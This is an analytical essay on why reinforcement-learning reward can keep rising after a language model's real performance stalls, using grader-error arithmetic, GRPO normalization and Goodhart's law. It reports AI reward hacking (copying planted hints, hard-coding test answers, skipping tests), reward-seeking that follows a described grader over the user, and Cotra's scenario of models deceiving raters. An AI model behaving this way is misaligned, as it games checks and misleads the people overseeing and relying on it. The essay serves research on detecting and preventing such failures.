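# Reward gains after a model's real task performance has stopped improving

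## The argument and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces an output, something grades it, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Because the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, it can keep rising while the model gets no better at the task. A natural inference is that the extra score then comes from mistakes in the grading.

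### How a score trains a model

The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For example, a model learning to write code might be asked for a function that returns the number of days between two dates. The training algorithm then draws several programs from the policy, perhaps eight. The grader is whatever turns an output into a reward. Here it is a suite of ten unit tests, each of which runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with a known answer. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise.

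Suppose five of the eight pass, so the group's average reward is 0.625. Group-relative methods, in their simplest form, subtract that average from each program's reward, which leaves +0.375 for each program that passed and −0.625 for each that failed. The algorithm then makes the passing programs more likely under the policy and the failing ones less likely, samples new programs from the updated policy, and repeats this over thousands of tasks.

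The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reward hacking and unstable optimization become central concerns because the policy learns from samples of its own current behavior. If a wrong program passes the tests once by luck, the update makes the policy more likely to write it, so it appears more often in the next set of samples.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using automatic checks, such as tests or known answers. In other settings, the grader is a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a language model that scores answers against a rubric.

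All of these make mistakes. Suppose the ten tests use only pairs of dates that fall within one ordinary year. A program that ignores leap years passes every test, and so does a program that contains only a table of the ten expected answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such outputs accepted errors, because the grader rewards them although they fail the intended task. The opposite mistake is a rejected correct answer. If the person who wrote a test thought 1900 was a leap year, the test's expected answer for the number of days between 1 January 1900 and 1 January 1901 is 366, and a correct program, which returns 365, fails it.

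Intended performance is how well the output does what the designers wanted, whether or not the grader can measure it. For the date function, that means correct answers on all dates, including those no test covers.

### The argument

With these terms the inference takes four lines:

1. The reward for an output is its intended performance plus the grader's error.
2. The policy's intended performance has stopped rising.
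3. Training still raises the policy's average reward.
4. So the rise in reward comes from the grader's error.

For pass/fail tests, the first premise is simple arithmetic. Moya and colleagues assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer, so the average reward equals the share of correct outputs plus the share of accepted errors. Suppose 70% of a policy's programs are correct, 10% are accepted errors and 20% fail the tests, giving an average reward of 0.80. Some weeks later the average reward has risen to 0.92, but a careful audit finds that still only 70% of the programs are correct. Accepted errors must have risen from 10% to 22%. No one could have learned this from the reward log alone, because correct outputs and accepted errors receive the same reward.

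Versions of this argument are common in the field, but they usually describe a curve rather than set out a chain of premises. Lambert's textbook on training with human preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes closest to the full argument. He describes reinforcement learning as an optimizer strong enough to "pull all the possible increase in reward out of the environment", and he attributes the late gains, which no outside evaluation confirms, to "areas of the reward model that do not map to real usage". He also distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones, whereas here the model does get better at what the grader measures, but that measure was never quite right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term reward overoptimization for the same pattern,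 in which the training score keeps improving while actual quality stops improving and eventually falls.

That last step, the fall, goes beyond the four lines, which require only a plateau. This difference affects whether the result counts as reward hacking. Moya and colleagues use a formal definition from Skalse and others, under which a training reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one earns more of that reward than the other but does worse at the true goal. The two policies in the example above do not meet this definition, because both are correct 70% of the time. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define reward hacking more loosely as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward that departs from what the designers prefer. The extra 12 points of accepted errors could meet that definition.

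"Error" in the conclusion also has a narrower meaning than usual, because an error that is the same for every output cannot make the reward rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds a fixed constant to the true value. This grader ranks outputs exactly as a perfect grader would, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs does no systematic harm. A unit test that every program passes is harmless for the same reason. For the argument to hold, the error has to inflate the scores of some outputs more than others, and training has to move the policy toward the outputs with more inflated scores.

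Not every gain from grader error is cheating. If the grader can also reject correct answers, average reward equals the share of answers that are correct, minus the share that are correct but rejected, plus the share that are wrong but accepted. A policy can then raise its reward by writing its correct programs in a form that the tests accept. This gain comes from grader error, as line 4 requires, but there is little reason to object to it.

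### Three meanings of saturation

Most of the confusion comes from the second premise. Saturation is the state in which further training no longer improves intended performance, but people use the word for three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the policy has solved the task, and no output could be better than those it already produces. For example, every date function it writes handles leap years, century years and dates in reverse order. Real performance can't improve, so if reward still rises, grader error must account for the whole increase. But it may well be impossible for reward to rise. If the tests accept every correct program, the reward is already at its maximum of 1.

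Once a policy has solved a task, its reward can keep rising only if the grader can award more than the honest ceiling, the highest average reward the policy can get by doing the intended task without help from grader errors. If the suite has ten correct tests plus the faulty 1900 test, and the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a correct program earns 10/11, which is the honest ceiling. The remaining 1/11 is a residual gain, meaning reward still available above the ceiling, and the policy can earn it only by getting the year 1900 wrong. Residual gains are more common with a learned reward model, since it can score two equally good answers differently, for instance because one is longer or sounds more confident.

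Much more often, probably, people mean a plateau, where better outputs exist but the policy has stopped finding them. For example, a policy might solve 70% of its programming tasks, while the rest need an algorithm that it never samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, similarly defines saturation as the point where training has reinforced essentially all of the success the base model was capable of on the task. It distinguishes this from a stalled run, in which the attempts within each group all start to come out the same early on and the learning signal disappears. In a saturated run, the attempts still differ, but their average is near a ceiling.

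The argument is weaker on a plateau than on a solved task, because the plateau may be a limit of the current policy and not of the task. If intended performance stayed at 70% while reward rose from 0.80 to 0.92, the increase still came from grader error, whatever caused the plateau. But a plateau doesn't show that later reward gains will also be illegitimate. The model may later sample the missing algorithm, which could pass the tests and become more likely, and intended performance would then improve again.

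The remaining use of the word refers to a score at its maximum, when every program passes every test. Group-relative training then stops. As *Why2Speak* (2026) explains, when all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, each one's reward minus the group average is zero, and the algorithm makes no update. The same happens when every attempt fails. The third premise is now false, and there is no rise to explain. A perfect score also doesn't establish that the programs are good. If the tests use only ordinary years, all eight programs can score 1 whether they handle leap years or ignore them.

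A reward curve that levels off at the top of its range is weak evidence that the task is solved. A plateau in true performance is also weak evidence that better performance is impossible. The argument applies only when true performance is flat while reward is still rising, and a run that is saturated in one of the three senses does not necessarily meet both conditions.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

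People draw two different conclusions from residual gains. The first is that, late in training, the policy increasingly engages in reward hacking, which means producing outputs that earn reward while failing or harming the intended task. The second is that the policy becomes reward-seeking, which means it chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. The second claim is much stronger because it is about what drives the behavior, and an action can be rewarded many times even if the policy never chose it in expectation of reward.

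*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and conditioning behavior on what one believes it rewards. It says of reward-seeking and reward hacking that "neither implies the other". The paper's example of hacking without seeking is a coding model that has a narrow habit of marking difficult tests so that the test software skips them, and never reasons about rewards. A policy can also seek reward without hacking. It might write a correct date function because it expects correct functions to pass, and as long as the grader makes no mistakes, its programs will look just like those of a policy that writes correct functions for any other reason.

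The difference shows when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. In one evaluation reported by Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A checkpoint from late in training reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Where the four-line argument applies, it supports a claim about which outputs training reinforces. Concluding that a policy seeks reward requires a further claim about what the policy learns from that reinforcement. Ngo and colleagues point out that a policy could in principle become fixated on the feedback mechanism even if the reward were specified perfectly.

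### Cotra's claim about the highest-reward strategy

Much of the worry about reward-seeking goes back to Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), which does not mention plateaus. It imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one very capable model on a wide range of tasks. The people who rate the model's work make systematic errors because they hold some false beliefs, like quick fixes, and give too little weight to rare disasters. When the raters are wrong and the model knows better, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Over the whole of training, she concludes, "being straightforwardly obedient and honest does not maximize reward". The strategy that maximizes reward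 is to behave well in general and deceive wherever deception earns more, which she calls playing the training game. Honesty can earn as much only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would earn more.

This is a claim about where the maximum lies. It holds throughout training, even at the start when most of the honest gains are still ahead, so it does not require saturation in any of the three senses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) restates it for a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A model motivated only to pass the correct tests earns less reward than it could by also passing the erroneous tests and raising the reward model's score.

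But a policy need not reach the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that many current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have increased their reward, because those hacks never appeared in the samples. Cotra considered the related hope that training might favor honest strategies because they are simpler or more natural, even if they earn somewhat less reward, but she did not find the arguments for it compelling. She thought it unwise to bet that training would be strong enough to produce a transformative model yet fail to push it toward dishonest strategies that earn more reward.

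The saturation argument seems to close this gap. If the honest gains have run out and reward still rises, the policy is moving toward the grader's errors, and one no longer has to guess whether training will find them. The argument also suggests that honest learning comes first and exploitation afterwards, which not everyone accepts. *We need to RL less* (2026), a forum post, attributes the hacking in recent models to heavy training at the edge of their competence, on tasks that they usually fail and are far from having solved.

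The evidence has to settle three questions. The first is whether a plateau in real performance implies that further reward gains come from grader error, and for which kinds of grader and which sense of saturation. The second is how often reward keeps climbing in actual training runs while real performance stays flat. The third is whether the policy in those runs learns a set of narrow tricks or a general habit of working for the reward.

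## What the training signal contains when real performance is at its peak

A policy's average reward R is its intended performance V plus the grader's average error E, all measured on the same scale. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises R fastest, which is given by the slope of V plus the slope of E. If V is at a smooth maximum, its slope is zero, so the training update comes entirely from the slope of E.

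### A smooth peak

Suppose training can change only the length of a policy's answers. Let x be the answer length minus the ideal length. Quality is V = −ax²/2, which falls on either side of the ideal, more sharply for larger a. The grader gives too much credit for length, which adds E = bx to the reward, so R = bx − ax²/2.

At x = 0, intended performance V is at its peak and has zero slope. The grader's error E has slope b there, so training lengthens the answers. It stops at x = b/a, where V falls as fast as E rises. By then E has added b²/a to the reward and the drop in V has removed b²/(2a). Reward has therefore risen by b²/(2a), the same amount by which intended performance has fallen.

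At the peak, real performance has zero slope, so the grader's excess reward for length alone sets the direction of this move, however small b is. The final loss in real performance does depend on b, and halving b cuts that loss to a quarter.

Most of the loss also comes late. A tenth of the way to b/a, the policy has gained 19% of the extra reward, while quality has fallen by only 1% of its eventual loss. An auditor at that stage would see rising reward and what looks like flat performance, as in the four-line argument, because the real decline would still be too small to measure.

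Some features don't affect quality. If readers are equally happy with bullet points and with prose, then a is zero for that feature, and a grader that scores bullet points higher will train the policy to use them everywhere. Reward rises because of grader error, but performance does not fall.

### Pass/fail graders

When a policy answers every question correctly under a pass/fail grader, V is at its upper limit of 1. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer, and 1% of the policy's outputs change from correct answers to accepted errors. V falls by 0.01, E rises by 0.01, and R stays at 1. Unlike on the smooth hill, V falls in proportion to the change, however small the change is. The policy already receives the maximum reward, so grading errors cannot increase it.

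Moya and colleagues analyze what happens on the way to that point. They sort outputs into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers, and track two quantities. The acceptance rate p is the share of outputs that are accepted, which is also the average reward. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. The earlier policy, with 70% correct programs and 10% accepted errors, has p = 0.80 and q = 0.125.

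They model training as gradient flow, an idealization in which the policy takes infinitely small steps along the exact slope of average reward. Under gradient flow p can never fall, but q can move either way. To see which way, let g be the direction in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and let h and n be the same for hacks and for rejected answers. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at the rate

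p(1 − p) × [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² ].

Moya and colleagues call the last term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because more of the training signal comes from hacks when more of the passing outputs are hacks. They call the other term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. For example, if correct programs tend to be shorter than failing ones, and a bare table of the expected answers is shorter still, then training toward shorter programs favors the table most. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs the hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

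The factor p(1 − p) matters most for the saturation argument. It is 0.25 when half the outputs pass and about 0.01 when 99% pass. With this kind of grader, the shift toward hacks therefore shrinks as the score approaches its maximum, unless the bracketed term grows to compensate.

The simplest case has one prompt with one output of each kind, and a separate adjustable parameter for each output. The bracket is then 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows only if hacks are already more common than correct answers. If 70% of outputs were correct and 10% were hacks at the start, training would make the hacks rarer. Accepted errors could climb from 10% to 22% while correct answers stayed at 70% only if something else were happening, such as training on a second set of prompts where the policy has no correct answer to compete with the hacks.

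Moya and colleagues also give the exact condition for correctness to fall while reward rises, which is that p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. The shift toward hacks then removes more correct answers than the rising pass rate adds. At the turning point the two effects are equal, correctness is momentarily flat, and accepted errors account for all of the rise in reward.

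They tested this on a small artificial problem with eight prompts, known labels for every response, and an initial pass rate of two thirds. When hacks made up 10% of the passing responses at the start, correctness and reward rose together for the whole run. At 30%, correctness rose, peaked and then declined while reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness declined throughout. They then held the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. This alone could make the decline start earlier or remove it. So the peak in the 30% case depended on the path that training took, since better policies existed and would have earned just as much reward.

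Their language-model experiment shows the same thing more starkly. They gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a rule for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, so the right answer had twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair but at least one error elsewhere, so a model that copied the hint would pass with a wrong answer. They first trained the model with supervised learning on a mixture of correct, copied and failing answers, then with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on a total of 320 responses. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of fully correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

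The honest ceiling in this task was 1 because the grader accepted every correct answer, so hacking could not raise the reward above it. The policy still ended up copying hints almost every time. Hacks earned the same reward as correct answers, they started out more common (39.1% of responses against 30.5%), and copying is probably easier for so small a model than doing the replacements. The experimenters planted the hint and taught the model to copy it, so the result is little guide to how often this happens elsewhere. But it shows that removing the extra reward above the honest ceiling is not enough to prevent hacking, because a policy can drift into hacking long before it has solved the task.

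### What the training record can reveal

The reward log alone is not enough to determine which kind of rise is under way. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record is not enough either, even if it contains every prompt, response, gradient and parameter value.

The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with the same grader and the same random seed. In one, every passing answer is correct, and in the other, some passing answers are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so every step is identical in both worlds, and so is the training record. Any alarm computed from that record therefore goes off equally often in both, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

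Knowing that some passing answers are hacks doesn't help to identify which ones. Two worlds can have the same record even if the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. A monitor that uses only the record gives a passing answer the same label in both worlds, so if the label is right in one, it is wrong in the other. No adjustment computed from the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because an adjustment that did this in one world would remove correct answers and keep the hacks in the other.

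This applies to the usual safeguard of penalizing KL distance, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty does limit hacking. If the KL distance is 0.02, the share of hacks can't differ from the starting model's by more than 10 percentage points. But the same limit applies to the share of correct answers, because the penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, regardless of whether the change is good or bad.

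As Moya and colleagues state, the result is narrow. It rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of right and wrong to the passing answers. A person who reads a program and sees a table of ten expected answers can tell that the program is incorrect, because they know something about the task that the pass/fail verdicts do not contain.

The proposed remedy is to audit a portion of the passing answers, estimate the direction in which audited hacks become more likely, remove the part of that direction that would change the pass rate, and subtract the rest from the training step. Since the pass rate is the sum of correct answers and hacks, any reduction in hacks from this correction is matched by an equal increase in correct answers. In the idealized model with full auditing, the hacked share decays toward a floor that is lower when the correction is stronger and higher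 when the reward pushes harder toward hacks.

In the digit task, the correction raised the same starting model to 97.2% correct when every passing answer was audited, and to 95.2% when a quarter were, which took about 72 labels per run. Subtracting the audited hacks without the extra step did equally well by the end (98.4% with full auditing), but improved more slowly. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the labels, which fits the proof.

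### Where leftover reward comes from

If a solved task with a pass/fail grader has no reward left to gain, any further gain must come from a task that isn't fully solved or a grader that isn't pass/fail. With a pass/fail grader, every output that earns no reward is either a correct answer that the grader rejected or a wrong answer. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are correct, and the grader rejects all the wrong answers as well as correct answers that make up 4% of the total. The average reward is then 0.86, with 0.04 lost to rejected correct answers and 0.10 to wrong ones.

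**Rejected correct answers** are harmless if the grader would have accepted the same answer in another form. In the digit task, for example, the grader gave no reward for the right digits unless they were on a last line beginning "Final answer:". A model that learns to add this line raises E from a negative value toward zero while V stays the same. Such gains bring the policy up to its honest ceiling, and they can account for much of the increase in reward while real performance is flat.

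Some tests, like the faulty 1900 test, reject every correct answer, whatever its format. The part of the gap caused by these tests lies above the honest ceiling, and training to close it pushes the model directly away from the intended task.

Moya and colleagues point out that when the grader can reject correct answers, total correctness may fall even while hacks are becoming rarer. This happens if rejected correct answers decline faster than accepted correct answers increase.

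**Tasks the policy cannot solve** are probably a larger source, at least for programming and mathematics, because most training sets include some problems beyond the model's ability. Honest attempts at these tasks score 0, but if the grader has a flaw that the policy sometimes triggers, a wrong answer can score 1. Since none of the samples are correct, the task's whole training signal then comes from grader error. Solved tasks give almost no signal, so a policy whose overall performance has plateaued may be learning almost entirely from tasks where only hacks are rewarded.

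If the policy eventually samples a correct solution to an unsolved problem, that solution also earns 1, and the maximum reward the policy can earn by solving problems correctly rises. Until then, the danger from the gap between that maximum and full reward depends on how readily the grader accepts incorrect solutions. With a proof checker that accepts no false proofs, the gap on unsolved problems is large, but the policy can't exploit the checker to close it.

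**Open-ended scores** can still rise on tasks that the policy has solved. If an excellent answer scores 0.97, an equally good but longer one might score 0.99. The smooth-peak calculation applies most directly to these scores. How far reward can rise above the honest ceiling depends on the size and rarity of the grader's largest errors.

In principle, capping the reward would remove the incentive. If the designer knows the highest reward that real performance can earn, they can give no answer more than that. In the length example, the cap would be R = 0, which is reached at x = 0, so longer answers would earn nothing extra.

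The cap doesn't push the policy back, though, because every x between 0 and 2b/a earns the same capped reward. At x = 2b/a, performance has fallen by 2b²/a, four times the loss that uncapped training would have caused. If something else moved the policy into this range, the reward would not counteract that movement until x reached 2b/a.

Setting the cap is also difficult, because the designer must know how well an honest policy could do on each task, and a cap set too low also stops honest learning. Capping the reward for each output does nothing when rewards are pass/fail, because every output earns 0 or 1 and the honest ceiling of 0.86 in the example above is an average. Stopping the run when the average reaches 0.86 isn't safe either, because a policy can reach that average with 76% honest passes and 10% hacks. The designer would need to repair or drop the tasks that cause the gap.

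### How strongly a small difference counts

So far, the slope of average reward has determined the size of the push. Many current training runs instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the difference is large near the ceiling. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, as the simplest group-relative methods do, but then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the output's advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers that output's probability.

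If seven of eight outputs score 0.97 and one scores 0.99, the average is 0.9725 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066. The best output is 0.0175 above the average, and dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 2.65. On a hard problem where one output passes and seven fail, the passing output is 0.875 above the average and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is again about 2.65.

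| Rewards in a group of eight | Odd one out, minus the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| one pass, seven failures | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| one at 0.99, seven at 0.97 | +0.0175 | +2.65 |
| seven passes, one failure | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| all equal | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences in reward. A two-point difference caused by a quirk of the reward model counts for as much as the first solution to a problem the policy had always failed. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes little difference at this scale. With Moya and colleagues' value of 0.0001, the advantage in the second row is still 2.61. It drops well below that only when the rewards within a group differ by about as little as the constant.

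The long-run effect depends on the kind of error. If the 0.02 is random noise, a different output scores highest each time and the updates mostly cancel, but if the reward model consistently gives longer answers higher scores, the updates add up. The saturation argument for open-ended scores is therefore strongest under GRPO, because real differences between the outputs shrink as the policy nears its best performance, and the normalization scales up whatever systematic differences remain.

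The effect is milder with pass/fail rewards. If p is the pass rate on a prompt, the slope of the average reward contains the factor p(1 − p), and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into roughly its square root. At a pass rate of 99%, the plain signal is about 4% as strong as at 50%, and the normalized signal is about 20% as strong. Both still approach zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. At a 99% pass rate, all eight attempts in a group of eight are correct 92% of the time, and those groups produce no update.

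Without the division, small differences stay small, and the lone output at 0.99 gets a push fifty times weaker than the lone pass does. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the slope of expected reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on output length and on how sensitive the model is to its parameters. A fiftyfold drop in the standard deviation lowers this limit about fourteenfold. They also showed that the signal vanishes under proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used training algorithm.

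The limit holds whether the expected reward is high or low. A prompt gives almost no signal when the model's answers are all excellent or all equally poor, so a flat reward curve could mean either. Razin and colleagues found many prompts of the second kind in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. In two of these three, prompts with more varied rewards under the starting model tended to show larger reward changes during reinforcement learning (correlations of 0.48 and 0.46). Under supervised training on good answers, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16. The policy could learn better answers from examples, but the reward signal was too weak to lead it to them.

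Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, but Razin and colleagues explain that this doesn't undo the vanishing gradient for a single low-variance prompt. Adam rescales the whole batch together, so that prompt's contribution stays negligible next to the others. If nearly every prompt in the batch were close to its ceiling, the policy would no longer be protected from these small gradients, because there would be no larger ones to outweigh them.

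In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model barely separates the outputs a policy is likely to produce, both the training score and true quality rise very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a method that does not divide by each group's standard deviation. A reward model with perfect rankings but little spread between scores did worse than several less accurate ones with more spread. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the imperfect reward models.

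A grader that gives good answers similar scores provides little training signal to a policy at its peak, whether or not the remaining score differences reflect real quality. A grader that spreads its scores widely trains the policy faster while performance is improving, but if it also spreads them among answers of equal quality, it pushes the policy harder once real performance has stopped improving.

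### Errors that do no harm

Not every grading error can affect what the model learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on true performance during training. Its theory assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, so it is more useful for understanding mechanisms than for predicting any given run.

A grading error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored output still gets less than the policy's average reward. Training makes below-average outputs less likely, so when the average is 0.8, it matters little whether a bad answer gets 0.2 or 0.5. The exception is an output that closely resembles high-scoring ones and becomes more likely along with them. As the average reward rises, fewer errors can do harm. A bad answer wrongly scored 0.9 can strongly pull a policy that averages 0.6 toward it. Once good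 answers score 0.97, only outputs that score higher can pull the policy away from them, and no output can score higher if the grader is pass/fail and every answer already passes.

Errors on very improbable outputs are benign as well. Shang and colleagues proved that this holds even if every possible output contributes to the update, not just those the policy samples, because each output's contribution is proportional to its probability. But the probability below which an error is sure to be negligible shrinks exponentially with training time, so an exploit that is too rare to matter in a short run may matter in a long one.

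Some grader errors can help training. Shang and colleagues consider a best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output, accurate rewards first concentrate it there. Its outputs then all score about the same, so the training signal fades and the policy can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output at −1 sends the policy straight to the best one. With the accurate grader, V plateaus at 0.8 even though the best output would earn 0.2 more.

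They found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to write responses that met two constraints, one of which might be starting with a verb. In one version each constraint earned half a point, and in the other only responses that met both earned anything. When the model initially met one constraint far more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one under half credit, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In some of these uneven cases, though, half credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed. When the model was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both schemes tended to work.

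## Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects near the ceiling

The harm from a grading error depends on which outputs' scores it inflates, and Goodhart's law helps sort the cases. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. A common shorter version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

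Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant had proposed in an earlier online post. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in that score. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outputs to a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Adversarial Goodhart happens when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection on an imperfect score, so they are the most relevant to the saturation argument.

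### Regressional Goodhart

Let V and E now stand for the quality of a single output and the grader's error on it, so that its reward is R = V + E. Suppose that across the outputs a policy might give to one prompt, V and E are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. An output with a high score then probably has above-average quality and a favorable error, in fixed proportions:

expected V, given R = R × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

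The share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is 1/1.25, or 80%. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.1 and the error stays the same, the share is 0.01/0.26, or about 4%.

For example, suppose someone draws eight outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

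| | Quality varies widely | Quality hardly varies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score of the best of eight | 1.59 | 0.73 |
| Part that is real quality | 1.27 | 0.03 |
| Part that is error | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Selecting for high scores now mostly selects for error, although the grader is no worse than before. The real part is still positive in the right-hand column, however. As long as the error is normal and independent of quality, higher-scoring outputs are never worse on average, so the highest-scoring output is still the best choice, but taking its score at face value would be a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional effect the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with any inexact measure.

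The share of the training signal that comes from error depends on how much quality varies, not on how high it is. If a policy always solves 70% of its tasks and never solves the rest, its quality doesn't vary on any single prompt. Under group-relative training, its whole training signal therefore comes from error, even though 30% of the tasks remain unsolved.

The same share appears in an idealized version of training. Suppose a designer maximizes average reward minus a penalty on KL distance. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(λR), where λ is larger for a weaker penalty. As λ increases, average quality rises at the rate var(V) + cov(V, E) and average error rises at the rate var(E) + cov(V, E), where the variances and covariance are measured on the current policy's outputs. If quality and error are uncorrelated, quality's share of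 the reward gain is again var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)), and the distributions no longer have to be normal.

These rates also imply that quality falls exactly when the correlation between quality and error is below −sd(V)/sd(E), where sd is the standard deviation. If sd(V) is 1 and sd(E) is 0.5, the correlation would have to be below −2, which is impossible. If sd(V) is only 0.1, any correlation below −0.2 is enough. Saturation doesn't lower quality by itself, but it narrows the variation in quality. A mild tendency to overrate worse answers doesn't make quality fall while that variation is wide, but it can once the variation is small.

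### Whether the regressional effect is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, disputes the label using Garrabrant's example of height and basketball. The best player is not the tallest person, but if taller people are better players on average at every height, then height remains as good a guide after someone starts selecting on it as it was before, and the pattern does not collapse. The example shows only that an imperfect measure leads to imperfect choices, which is clear without Goodhart's law. The post favors reserving the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable loss.

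The author concedes that people underestimate how far apart the extremes of two highly correlated quantities can be, so the effect might deserve the name. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already conceded or addressed much of this, including the link to diverging extremes. The paper acknowledges that its categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

The objection is right as long as the spread of quality stays fixed. In the example with an 80% share, quality makes up 80% of the expected score at every level. But the post sets aside as a technicality that correlations usually weaken over a narrower range, and near saturation this is the main effect. Training narrows the spread of quality, and in the example the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.89 to 0.20. Optimization has then turned the score from a good guide to the policy's outputs into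 a poor one, so the regressional effect, applied to a policy in training, fits even the strict reading of the law.

### Extremal Goodhart

A grader can be accurate on nearly all of a model's ordinary outputs and still be badly wrong about those it produces after long optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is **model insufficiency**, where the grader has learned an approximation that is accurate only near its training data. Suppose the quality of an answer is x − 0.1x², where x is the length of the explanation in hundreds of words. Quality rises until the explanation reaches 500 words, then falls. If the raters who supplied the training data saw only explanations of up to 100 words, they saw a range where quality is almost a straight line. Within that range, a reward model that fits the line 0.9x + 0.02 is never off by more than about 0.02.

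At 500 words, the true quality is 2.5 and the reward model's score is 4.5. At 1,000 words, the quality is 0 and the score is 9.0. Training on this reward model improves answers up to 500 words and makes them worse beyond that, but the scores don't show where quality starts to fall. This is the same smooth peak as in the previous section, but this example also gives a reason for the grader's error to increase there.

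The other is a **change in regime**, where the relation differs between regions. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The ten-test suite for the date function has a similar weakness. Passing ten well-chosen tests is strong evidence that a program written in good faith is correct, but it is no evidence of correctness if the program is just a table of the ten expected answers. Hardly anyone writes such a program until something rewards it.

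In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a flawed grader to score them. The proxy score equaled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. They then used best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

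If the flaw affects the top 5% of responses, a single draw has a 5% chance of landing there. The chance rises to about half for the best of 14 and 92% for the best of 50. From about 50 draws onward, a softer rule that usually but not always returns the top response earned about 10% more true reward than always returning it. The experiment shows how a grader that is right about 95% of outputs can be wrong about nearly all the outputs that selection returns, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are, because Khalaf and colleagues planted this one.

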